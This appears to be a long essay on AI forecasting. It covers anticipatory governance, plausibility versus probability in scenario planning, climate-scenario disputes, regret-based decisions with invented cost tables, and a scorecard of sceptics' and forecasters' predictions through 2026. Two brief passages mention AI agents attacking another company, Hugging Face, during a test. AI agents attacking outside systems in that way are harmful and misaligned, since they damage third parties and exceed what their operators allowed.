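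The US National Science Foundation gave Arizona State University $6.2 million to put the idea into practice from 2005 to 2010. *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston, 2010) describes the work of the centre, which Guston led. He compares anticipation to building a capacity to act, and distinguishes it from prediction.

The centre worked on three capacities: foresight, engagement and integration. For foresight, its staff wrote descriptions of future products and held scenario workshops with laboratories. One laboratory was building a tabletop device to detect signs of disease in blood, urine or saliva before symptoms appear, and its researchers changed their focus after the workshop. For engagement, the centre ran a National Citizens' Technology Forum in six places in 2008. Members of the public read background material, questioned experts and wrote recommendations on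 using nanotechnology to enhance human abilities. For integration, doctoral students worked alongside scientists in laboratories in North America, Europe and East Asia, and some of the scientists changed how they worked.

Guston argues that these activities depend on one another, since the public needs futures to discuss and laboratory researchers need to know what the public values. His evidence comes from his own centre and is mostly about changes in laboratories, not changes in nanotechnology's effects on society.

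Anticipatory governance would be harder to apply to AI because the leading companies do much of their work in private. The centre struggled to recruit scientists even at its own university. A mass mailing failed, and most of those who came already knew the centre or had worked on science policy. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026 come closest to integration, but their job is to check safety, not to bring public values into decisions about what to build.

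### How people judge plausibility

Foresight without prediction still needs a way to exclude fantasies. Selin (2014), in *Negotiating Plausibility*, describes how the Arizona centre did this with short accounts of imagined products, which its staff drew from scientific papers, popular science and science fiction. They asked scientists four questions about each one:

- Is the technology possible within current understanding, and is the description accurate?
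- Does the description capture what is interesting about this line of research?
- Is there a better way to achieve the same function?
- What changes would make it more plausible?

The scientists also suggested search terms, which colleagues at Georgia Tech used to check whether anyone was already publishing on the subject. Finally, the scientists worked backwards from the product to current research, listing the obstacles and estimating when somebody might overcome them.

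A senior scientist immediately approved the idea of a system for screening the DNA in a city's sewage. The centre changed the idea of a single memory chip in the brain to a network of chips, because nobody knew exactly where memory resides. It dropped the idea of a tattoo whose magnetic ink the wearer could rearrange, after an engineer calculated that a magnet strong enough to move the ink would pull it out of the skin. The engineer then designed a removable tattoo.

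Known physics ruled out the adjustable tattoo, but no comparable calculation rules out AGI by 2030. When scientists objected that nobody was doing the necessary work, the facilitator asked whether the device would work if someone overcame one technical hurdle. A "plausible" product was therefore one that would work if the missing discoveries were made, regardless of how likely those discoveries were. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann had warned in 2007 that ethicists often begin with such an "if" and end up treating the imagined technology as if it were on its way. In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, he also questions the seemingly obvious idea that if we want to be prepared, we need knowledge of possible futures.

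Other researchers use broader criteria. Wiek, Keeler and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, count a scenario as plausible only if there is enough evidence to consider it "occurrable". *Future of work in 2050* borrows three consistency tests from the scenario planner Paul Schoemaker, who rejected scenarios if their trends ran on incompatible time frames, their outcomes contradicted each other, or major players took unlikely positions. *Software-Engineering-as-an-Artifact* (2026) tests two scenarios for the future of programming by asking practitioners whether each could happen, is consistent, helps with decisions, challenges conventional wisdom and differs conceptually from current practice. It also asks them how desirable each scenario is, since practitioners who like a future may work to bring it about.

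*Polyscene* (2026) turns plausibility into conditions that a computer can check. If a cartel imposes an embargo in a story, the embargo must be possible at that point, serve the cartel's goals and connect causally to other events, and the story must not loop. These checks are only as good as the goals the analyst gives each actor. If an analyst assumed that AI companies want only to win, for example, the pauses of 2026 would fail the checks.

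*Understanding "plausibility"* (2019) finds no consensus on what the word means or how to apply it. In *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, Ramírez and Selin (2014) recommend combining the two concepts in different ways rather than choosing between them.

### The quarrel over climate scenarios

Climate researchers have argued for 25 years about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of future emissions without calling any of them more likely than the others. A year later it projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that officials could not tell whether the top of that range was a serious danger or a remote one. He argued that readers would invent their own probabilities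 if experts gave none.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied that probabilities in natural science rest on repeated observation, which is impossible for the future of a society. Emissions also depend on human choices. They feared that Schneider's approach would replace acknowledged uncertainty with spurious expert opinion.

That same year, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% chance of warming between 1.7 and 4.9°C without climate policy. Equal odds depend on how the writers divide up the future. Britain's National Grid also declines to give probabilities, and *The Scenario Culture* (2019) quotes it as liking to believe that "each scenario is equally plausible". A reader who takes four such scenarios as equally likely gives each 25%. If the company split one of them into two versions, the same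 reader would give those two a combined 40%, although nothing in the world had changed.

The IPCC's later assessments used four pathways, also without probabilities. The highest, RCP8.5, assumed a large population, slow technical progress and heavy use of coal. Its designers meant it to represent the high end of futures without climate policy, but many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual", which readers easily take to mean the expected outcome. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that the label was misleading, because the pathway required a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended its use because total emissions since 2005 had matched RCP8.5 to within 1%. Both observations can be true, since the pathways differ little in their first 15 years. In 2021 the IPCC still gave its scenarios no general probabilities,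 but it said very high-emission scenarios had a low likelihood because of changes in the energy sector.

Schneider was right about readers, who inferred probabilities from a label when the scientists gave none. But Grübler and Nakicenovic were right that choices matter. RCP8.5 now seems unlikely partly because governments supported wind and solar power. *The Scenario Culture* adds that governments may react to the scenarios themselves, which would change the probabilities. People may likewise react to a published AGI date in ways that change how likely it is to be correct.

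Researchers can also reach firm conclusions about plausibility without giving a number. In 2021 a group in Hamburg asked whether the world could plausibly reach deep decarbonisation by 2050. According to the oil company Shell's account of the study, *Are we now range bound on temperature* (2021), the group examined the social drivers needed for this, found that none had enough momentum, and concluded that the goal was not currently plausible. Most readers would take that to mean a low probability, but nobody can score it for accuracy as they could a forecast of 5%.

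### Government scenarios for AI

Governments have mostly followed the IPCC's early practice in their scenarios for AI. Before the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the UK Government Office for Science developed five scenarios for 2030 by varying AI's capability, ownership, safety and use, and the state of international relations. In "AI Disappoints", progress falls short of investors' hopes, while in "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge" a very capable system spreads quickly through the economy although people doubt its safety. The office intended the scenarios for testing policies, not as predictions.

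The OECD described four paths to 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on these in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and considered it plausible that progress would slow or plateau, continue, or accelerate dramatically. They also used numerical forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, much as Ramírez and Selin had recommended.

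The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues advises officials to use forecasts to structure scenarios, not to build plans around one date. It recommends choosing scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and have not been adequately prepared for. Officials should then separate policies that help in every scenario, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems, from those that depend on a timeline, such as strict safety rules in the near term. Safety measures should respond to what AI systems can do in tests, and help for workers should respond to observed changes in employment, although officials must set up the means of providing that help in advance.

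Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic triggers because AI has already passed several thresholds that once seemed remarkable without much change in policy. They also concede that many of the investments they discuss would not mature in time under the shortest credible timelines, so some of the policies they call robust still depend on having enough time.

### The argument for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from physics, but there is no comparable record or theory for AI. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament on long-term risks, the median specialist gave a 3% chance that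 AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of debate did not close the gap.

Judges could score forecasters on other rare events, but they would need many such events. If the true chance of each event is 0.4%, a forecaster who always says 3% worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.0007 (0.026²) per event, so it would take roughly a hundred unrelated events to tell her apart from a forecaster who says 0.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

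In *AI as Normal Technology*, they propose resilience instead, which means improving society's ability to cope with whatever happens. They favour technical expertise in government, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and stronger defences against attacks. They oppose policies that keep advanced AI in a few hands, because a theft or failure at one company could then affect everyone, and others would have had little chance to build defences.

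Resilience works if people can survive accidents and learn from them. Someone who thinks the first serious accident could be irreversible will want to prevent it. Whether to worry about such an accident depends on its probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider estimates of that probability unreliable. They can reply that the slow adoption they expect makes such an accident unlikely, but that is also a judgement about probability. An unreliable estimate can still be useful if every credible estimate would lead to the same decision.

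### One decision, worked both ways

Suppose a government is deciding whether to spend $10 billion on centres that would test advanced AI systems and help contain any that escaped. The centres would prevent 80% of the damage from AI accidents, and officials use four scenarios like the OECD's. The table shows the total cost in billions of dollars, including the damage that still occurs. The figures are invented.

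| Plan | Progress stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0 | 5 | 20 | 200 |
| Safeguard | 10 | 11 | 14 | 50 |

The officials need probabilities to calculate expected costs. If they give acceleration a 3% chance and divide the rest equally among the other three scenarios, the expected cost is about $14.1 billion without the safeguard and $12.8 billion with it, so they should fund it. If they give acceleration a 0.4% chance, the expected costs are $9.1 billion and $11.8 billion, so they should not. The safeguard lowers the expected cost only if the chance of acceleration is above about 2.2%. Two advisers who disagreed as widely as the tournament's specialists and superforecasters could therefore recommend opposite decisions.

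The officials can instead judge robustness by regret, the difference between a plan's cost and the cost of the best plan in the same scenario. The largest regret is $150 billion without the safeguard, which occurs if progress accelerates, and $10 billion with it, which occurs if progress stalls. An official who wants to minimize the largest regret therefore funds the safeguard, and doesn't need to estimate any probabilities to make that choice.

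The methods can disagree because expected value gives an unlikely scenario little weight, while the regret rule gives every listed scenario full weight, whether its chance is 3% or one in a million. But if the officials leave out acceleration as implausible, the largest regret is $6 billion without the safeguard and $10 billion with it, so the rule favors not funding it, and the dispute over probability becomes a dispute over which scenarios to list.

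### What a judgement of plausibility can hide

An experiment in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (2025) suggests that people may not distinguish plausibility from probability. Participants asked for extreme but still probable values for the outcomes in a scenario exercise chose values similar to those of participants asked for extreme but still plausible ones. Some planners explicitly put numbers on plausibility. ARCUS, a US consortium for Arctic research, describes a method in which participants score how plausible each projection is compared with the alternatives. If those scores add up to one, they closely resemble probabilities.

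Judgements of plausibility also favour the familiar. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* cites research in which participants in scenario exercises judged plausibility by past experience. A panel in 2015 would probably have dismissed a story in which hundreds of AI agents attacked another company during a test. Switching to probabilities doesn't solve this, because forecasters also rely on past events and can give odds only to possibilities they have thought of. Planners who include scenarios that challenge conventional wisdom may do better, though they have to decide how much to spend preparing for each one.

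Rejecting probabilities is hardest to defend when a budget has to be divided. Learning that a flood and an AI accident are both plausible would not help a minister split $10 billion between flood barriers and preventing AI accidents. *The Scenario Culture* suggests ranking scenarios by plausibility, but a ranking does not show whether the flood is twice or a hundred times as likely as the accident. Defenders of plausibility can answer that a false figure would be no better guide. That is a good argument against relying on a single figure, but a range such as 0.4% to 3% would still help.

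### Deciding under deep uncertainty

Some planners use probabilities without first agreeing on them. In the early 2000s Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for cases of deep uncertainty, in which people cannot agree on the odds or on how a system works. Analysts test a plan against many combinations of assumptions and look for those in which it fails. They then ask how likely those conditions would have to be for another plan to be better. In the safeguard example, the advisers would only need to agree on whether the chance of acceleration was above or below 2.2%.

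Analysts also use the failures to design better plans. Suppose the government could spend $2 billion now on staff and testing, and another $10 billion later if tests showed rapid progress. The centres would then arrive too late to prevent some of the damage, so suppose the total costs in the four scenarios were $2, $7, $18 and $82 billion. If the other three scenarios were equally likely, this staged plan would have the lowest average cost whenever the chance of acceleration was between about 0.6% and 7.7%. Advisers who put that chance at 1% and 3% could both support the plan, though one who put it at 0.4% still could not.

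Britain's Environment Agency plans London's flood defences in a similar way. Its Thames Estuary 2100 plan sets out a sequence of measures, from maintaining and raising existing defences to possibly building a new barrier, and staff monitor sea level and other indicators to decide when to act.

Sea level rises slowly enough for engineers to respond, but AI may not give officials as much warning. If progress accelerated before the government could build anything, the staged plan would cost $202 billion, which is the $2 billion already spent plus all the damage. Without enough warning to build, the staged plan would never be cheaper on average than having no safeguard.

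## Have the critics of AI hype predicted AI well?

Most STS critics of AI forecasting have never published a dated prediction. Saffron Huang objects to the search for accurate dates, Stirling and Smith ask who holds power over technological choices, and van Lente describes how promises become requirements but does not judge whether the promises will come true. None of their arguments depends on a particular view of what AI will be able to do in 2027. Most of the critics who did make checkable claims were cognitive scientists, linguists, philosophers or computer scientists.

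Test results can refute a claim about a technical limit, such as that language models will never reason reliably, but not a claim about whose interests a promise serves. Claims about adoption and money, such as that businesses will take up AI slowly or that investors have inflated a bubble, have to be checked against surveys, company accounts and share prices.

### A rule for choosing cases

Picking only the worst misses can make either side look foolish. A fairer comparison uses each speaker's best-known claim and, where the speaker published a list of predictions in advance, the whole list. The lists are better evidence than the best-known claims, because people tend to remember claims that went spectacularly wrong.

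Undated claims also favour enthusiasts over critics. A single success refutes the claim that AI cannot do something and confirms the claim that it will, but no number of failures settles either claim, because AI could still succeed later. A fair comparison therefore has to rest on claims that had a date or described the situation at the time.

### Claims about technical limits

Hubert Dreyfus argued in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that human intelligence depends on a sense of what matters in a situation, which nobody can write down as rules. Opponents took him to mean that computers would never play good chess, and in 1967 a program at MIT beat him. He protested that he had only described the programs of the day. The period's forecasters did worse. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten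 years, but no computer beat a reigning champion in a match until 1997. Today's language models learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, so their success does not refute Dreyfus's argument about rules.

The linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" in 2021 for language models that stitch together likely sequences of words without any reference to meaning. Their paper was mainly about risks, such as energy use and biased training data, and made no dated predictions. Bender had made a more testable claim a year earlier with Alexander Koller. They imagined an octopus that learns to imitate two people by listening in on the cable between them. They wrote that if one of the people were attacked by a bear and asked how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus would fail to help, because it had never connected words to things.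 Chatbots now answer such questions sensibly. Bender and Koller could reply that developers also train chatbots on human ratings, or that a sensible answer does not prove understanding. If they gave the second reply, no behaviour could count against their claim about meaning.

Gary Marcus's "Deep learning is hitting a wall" appeared in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. If the title meant that progress on tests was about to stop, it was wrong. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), Marcus interpreted the title more narrowly. He had argued that predicting words is not the same as comprehension and that scaling laws might not last. He now concluded that "pure" scaling had failed to produce AGI. He was right that models still made things up, but the word "pure" makes his claim about scaling very hard to test, because companies stopped relying on scale alone.

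The same word is also a problem in a claim by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote in June 2024 that there was virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to AGI. They were more cautious than Marcus about the near future, warning in December 2024 that it was too early to declare scaling dead. Marcus quotes an opposing claim by Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, who announced in May 2022 that "The Game is Over" and that the main remaining task was to make models bigger and more efficient. Companies have since added reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so his claim did not hold either.

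In late 2024, many people in the industry thought progress had stalled. The investor Marc Andreessen said in November that current models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". Marcus treated this as confirmation, and also cited Satya Nadella's remark that scaling laws are not physical laws. The reports had some basis, since the AI Futures Project's best guess in early 2026 was that no leading company had carried out a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. But capability kept growing by other means. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the best score on Epoch's capabilities index at 142 in December 2024, and by September 2026 the best score was 167.

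Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of the mathematics benchmark that OpenAI paid Epoch AI to build, show how quickly some limits disappeared. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. The two sets differ, and OpenAI had access to many FrontierMath problems, but neither fact could plausibly explain a gap that large.

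The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to be hard for AI. It consists of unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reports that Astra scored 62.7%, up from a best AI score of 0.5% in March. Astra scored 99.9% with software that OpenAI designed to manage the model's memory. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI, and Marcus disputes that it is. Sceptics can no longer cite this test, as they once did, but Astra's scores do not refute their views on AGI.

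### Adoption and money

Sceptics have done better on adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades because organisations change slowly. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026), reports Census Bureau figures showing that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. If it kept rising at that rate, about six points a year, half of firms would be using AI in early 2031. Using AI is also a much smaller change than reorganising around it.

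McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites studies that found productivity gains of 14% to 15% in customer support and 26% in software development. Such gains on individual tasks can take years to appear in a company's accounts. These figures are consistent with slow diffusion, but also with the early stage of fast diffusion.

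The sceptics' case is weakest on revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which forecasters expected AI systems to reach 88% on a programming test by the end of 2025. The systems reached 81%, but the forecasters underestimated the combined revenue of the AGI companies by about half. Ajeya Cotra, who took the survey in December 2024, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had also been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. Critics who call AI hype usually expect the opposite, with impressive tests and disappointing sales.

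Marcus's claim was about profits, and a company can have high revenue and still lose money. He also made predictions about share prices, which are easier to check. On 19 February 2025 he told readers to expect "a major correction, possibly soon". The S&P 500 reached a record that day and fell almost 19% by early April. But investors were mainly reacting to President Trump's tariffs, not to the reason Marcus had given, and the index was setting records again by the end of June.

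Marcus also thought that the valuations of major AI companies might start to fall in 2025. OpenAI's valuation instead rose from $300 billion in the spring to $500 billion in October. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he predicted that people would remember 2025 as the year of the peak bubble, though he added that valuations might rise before they fell.

The fall came about a year later. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, reports that Nvidia lost 47.5% and the S&P 500 lost 11.6% between 6 October and 20 November 2026. The technology-heavy Nasdaq had by then lost all its gains for the year, so an investor who took Marcus's advice and sold at New Year had missed no gains. According to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026), analysts blamed debt and doubtful returns, as Marcus had, and also the midterm elections and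 the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive. Zvi reports that Trump intervened to reinstate him.

It is also unclear how much of the AI bubble has burst. Fakti's *The AI bubble has partially burst, but the major risk remains* (2026) cites James Mackintosh of the *Wall Street Journal*, who thinks a "mini-bubble" in data centres and their suppliers has burst, but that nobody can yet tell whether a larger one is deflating too.

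Anyone who keeps predicting a crash will eventually be right. If AI shares have a 20% chance of a large fall in any year, someone who predicts one every year has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of being right at least once in five years. A critic therefore has to name the year to show forecasting skill, and the years Marcus named were too early.

### A sceptic's full list

Marcus deserves credit for publishing lists of predictions and returning to them. In *Review of past predictions*, written at the start of 2025, he admitted he had been "flat out wrong about investors" because he had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large round. He also conceded that AI-generated misinformation had done less harm than he had feared. He then sorted his predictions for 2025 by confidence, and a year later counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones as correct.

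The count is impressive, but many of the predictions were easy. In more than half, Marcus predicted that something would continue, such as hallucinations, copyright lawsuits or the limited use of driverless cars. If he had given each prediction a 90% chance, his average Brier score would be about 0.06, which is excellent, but anyone who assumed that 2025 would look much like 2024 would have scored about the same. Marcus also made riskier predictions, notably that no AI system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. He thinks that prediction held too.

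The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, closes with about ten predictions for the next year. Its team has graded 69 forecasts and counts 33 hits (48%), 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The team may be worse at forecasting than Marcus, or it may predict changes while he mostly predicts continuity. Hit rates cannot settle this, because Marcus and the team answered different questions and graded their own forecasts.

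### Sceptics with predictions still open

In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt (2025) responded to AI 2027 with about twenty predictions for the end of 2027, arguing that being right counts only if the prediction was public. Lunt expects language models to plateau because they are good at "shallow" thinking, such as recall and step-by-step logic, but bad at the unconscious search that produces good jokes and scientific ideas.

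Some of these predictions already look wrong. Lunt expected nothing particularly scary to happen, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Lunt also expected no important scientific breakthroughs from AI except by accident, but Zvi reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859, in a form that a computer can check. Lunt could point out that a mathematician was involved. Other predictions still look likely to hold, such as that no government committee will have the power to pause AI. The most important prediction is that AI will not outperform most AI researchers by the end of 2027. It contradicts the AI Futures Project's forecast of November 2026, so one of them will be wrong in about a year.

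Lunt's criticism of the forecasters' method may be fair even if superhuman AI researchers arrive when AI 2027 predicted. The forecasters estimated how long AI would take to get from superhuman coding to superhuman research. Lunt traced the estimate to four possibilities, to which they had given chances of 15%, 25%, 30% and 30%. Lunt argued that, with so little to go on, they had roughly divided 100% by the number of options.

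In 2022 Marcus offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AI would manage fewer than three of five tasks by 2029. One was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, and another was to turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. AI systems have since made a lot of progress on the proofs and much less on the cooking. Another sceptic predicted in April 2025 that on 1 January 2030 AGI would not exist and would "still not be imminent". Given a definition, a panel could probably decide whether AGI exists, but not whether it is imminent.

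### Forecasters under the same rule

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the group's quantitative predictions for 2025 with what happened. It estimates how fast reality moved relative to the AI 2027 scenario for each prediction, and concludes that progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over all 15 predictions gives 75%, but the group preferred to average over categories because seven of the predictions concern computing power.

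Some of the scenario's predictions were more accurate than others. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The leading American company was at most two months ahead of its rivals, instead of the predicted three to nine. The prediction of how much AI would speed up research was the least accurate. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, the group said this was mostly because it had lowered its estimate of the starting speedup.

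The verdict on a prediction can depend heavily on who grades it. AI 2027 predicted that by mid-2025 models would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, up from 72%. The group gave the best actual score as 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain, and called progress surprisingly slow. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) gave scores of 80% in August and 82% by the end of September for models from the same company, and called the prediction remarkably close. The higher scores probably come from letting a model make several attempts and submit the best.

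The benchmark was also faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 problems, which models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those audited, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution, even a perfect programmer could not have scored above about 84%.

The scenario's grades have since improved. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. In November it concluded that, if METR was right about Anthropic, AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario. The verdict therefore depends heavily on the date of grading. Wiblin (2026) describes how expectations of early AGI spread early in 2025 and receded in the second half of the year. A judge at the end of 2025 would have favoured Marcus, while one in November 2026 would have favoured Kokotajlo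 on technology and Marcus on share prices.

Kokotajlo also made predictions in 2021, in *What 2026 Looks Like*. His co-author Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that a reader in 2025 could mistake it for a slightly garbled history of the intervening years. Alexander was helping to launch AI 2027 at the time, so he was not a neutral judge.

Reviewers of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* found a clear difference between how its technical and political forecasts fared. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) scored the essay on evidence up to May 2026. Aschenbrenner expected models to improve a great deal by thinking longer before they answer, months before OpenAI released the first model that did so. The best model at the time scored 60% on a graduate-level science test, and he expected models to master it within a generation or two. A model has since scored 94%. He also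 correctly predicted that electricity would limit data centre construction.

Aschenbrenner's political predictions have mostly failed or not yet come true. The companies have not merged into a national project, Congress has not spent trillions, and the government has loosened the controls on chip exports that he expected it to tighten. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's major predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The clear miss was his prediction that openly available models would fade. He also expected a company to be earning $100 billion a year from AI by about the middle of 2026. Reuters reported that Anthropic, then among the largest sellers, had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

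This pattern partly supports the critics. Aschenbrenner could extend trends in computing power because many companies were working to increase it, but the decisions of a few officials did not follow a trend.

Forecasters also err in the sceptics' direction, by predicting too little progress. Scott Alexander's review of Cotra's *Biological Anchors*, quoted in the discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, found that she had been close on spending and the price of computing but had assumed that algorithms improve by about 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency multiplies by 3.7 at 30% a year and by 243 at 200%, so her median date of 2050 was probably much too late. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), likewise concluded from recent test results that its median expert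 was substantially underestimating progress.

Company leaders have the worst record on dates. Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025. According to Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), Dario Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, but that was eight months after the deadline and at a single company unusually keen on AI. Sam Altman's forecast that agents would join the workforce in 2025 came true mainly in programming. Newport's *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* describes OpenAI's agent spending fourteen minutes trying to pick a value from a drop-down menu.

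Redwood Research, which doubted Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027, still gave the company some credit for making one. It remains open.

The table sets the main claims side by side, as they stood in late November 2026.

| Who | Claim | Made | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | Computer is world chess champion | 1958 | 1968 | Missed by 29 years |
| Dreyfus | Written rules will not capture human skill | 1965 | None | Held so far |
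| Bender and Koller | A system trained only on text will fail at a novel emergency | 2020 | None | Refuted as a claim about behaviour |
| Marcus | Deep learning is hitting a wall | 2022 | None | Wrong about test scores, partly right about reliability |
| Musk | AI smarter than any human | 2024 | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Andreessen | Models are hitting a ceiling | 2024 | Then | Missed |
| Aschenbrenner | AGI strikingly plausible by 2027 | 2024 | End of 2027 | Open |
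| Marcus | 17 high-confidence predictions | 2025 | End of 2025 | 16 held, by his own count |
| Marcus | AI valuations may start to fall | 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed by about a year |
| Amodei | AI writes 90% of code | 2025 | September 2025 | Missed |
| AI 2027 | Numerical predictions for 2025 | 2025 | End of 2025 | About 65% of predicted pace, by its authors' own count |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI spreads over decades | 2025 | None | Consistent with evidence so far |
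| Lunt | AI does not outperform most AI researchers | 2025 | End of 2027 | Open |
| Anthropic | Powerful AI | 2025 | Early 2027 | Open |

Critics who predicted that AI would soon stop improving were wrong, as were company leaders who predicted that it would soon replace people. Independent forecasters usually predicted AI's capabilities more accurately than either group. The sceptics have the better record so far on adoption inside firms.

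### Whether a wrong forecast damages a critique of interests

A critic's mistake about technology weakens the rest of her argument only if the argument depends on it. One way to check is to suppose that AI will become as capable as its promoters claim, and see which objections still hold. Bender and her colleagues' complaint about the energy that large models use would become stronger, since people would use more capable models more. The worry that a few companies will decide for everyone would also become more serious. Huang's objection that AI 2027 hides the points at which people could choose differently would be unaffected.

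The charge of hype depends more on how AI turns out, because a promise is hype only if it goes beyond the evidence. If AGI arrives in 2028, the people who promised it in 2025 may still have been overconfident, but their critics could no longer call the promise empty. AGI's arrival would also undermine the theory of deep hype wherever that theory assumes AGI is not feasible. Marcus's argument that investors put half a trillion dollars into a misguided premise depends on AI companies failing to earn a return, so he needs evidence from the companies' accounts as well as from their models' mistakes.

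If a critic has repeatedly said that capabilities were out of reach shortly before companies demonstrated them, readers have good reason to discount her next such claim. They have much less reason to doubt her claims about who funds AI research, since she may know that subject well and others can check the claims in public records.

### Critics who decline to predict

Readers can still judge a critic who makes no forecast by the claims she makes. They can check whether the actors she says a scenario left out later changed events, whether a model contains the errors she describes, and whether forecasts attract money as she says.

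A critic's policy advice may also imply a probability, as recommending a patient plan over an urgent one does. If she says she would give the same advice whatever the probability, she is making a claim about payoffs, which others can examine instead.

However, if a critic declined to predict when AI shares would fall, Nvidia's losses do not show that she was right, and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis does not show that she was wrong.

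## What forecasters can change while keeping the numbers

A forecaster can answer many of the critics' objections and still publish dates and probabilities. Most of the changes are to the text accompanying a number, which can state the assumptions behind it and the interests of whoever produced it. The changes take space and effort, and a few make a forecast easier to dismiss.

### Conditions beside the date

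Critics say forecasts hide political choices. The simplest fix is to put the assumptions about spending and policy in the same sentence as the date, because readers tend to repeat that sentence and drop the rest. "AGI by 2032" would become "AGI by 2032 if companies keep doubling their spending on training each year and no government limits it". The AI Futures Project partly does this by assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown", but that phrase leaves out budgets.

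A forecaster can also use a condition as an excuse. If 2032 passes without AGI, she can claim that some condition failed. She can prevent this by stating in advance what would count as failure, for instance two years in which spending grows by less than half, or a legal pause of more than three months.

Describing a trend as something companies have produced under particular conditions helps to answer the charge of determinism. "The length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months" makes the growth sound automatic, whereas "Companies have recently doubled it about every four months, while spending far more on computing power" identifies who produced it and under what conditions. METR already gives doubling times for several starting dates, so readers can see that the figure depends on the period. This kind of wording can understate how reliable some patterns are. The link between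 compute and loss, for example, has held over an enormous range, and a forecaster should give that range as well.

### Two meanings of "if"

The conditional forecasts that Sarma and colleagues recommend would show officials what their decisions could achieve, but only if forecasters distinguish what is likely if a pause happens from what would result if officials chose to pause. The two forecasts can be very different.

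An invented example has 200 equally likely futures. In half of them AI advances fast, and governments, alarmed by what they see, usually pause it. In the other half AI advances slowly, and governments usually don't pause it.

| | Futures with a pause | AGI within five years | Futures without a pause | AGI within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advancing fast | 90 | 45 | 10 | 8 |
| AI advancing slowly | 10 | 1 | 90 | 18 |
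| Total | 100 | 46 | 100 | 26 |

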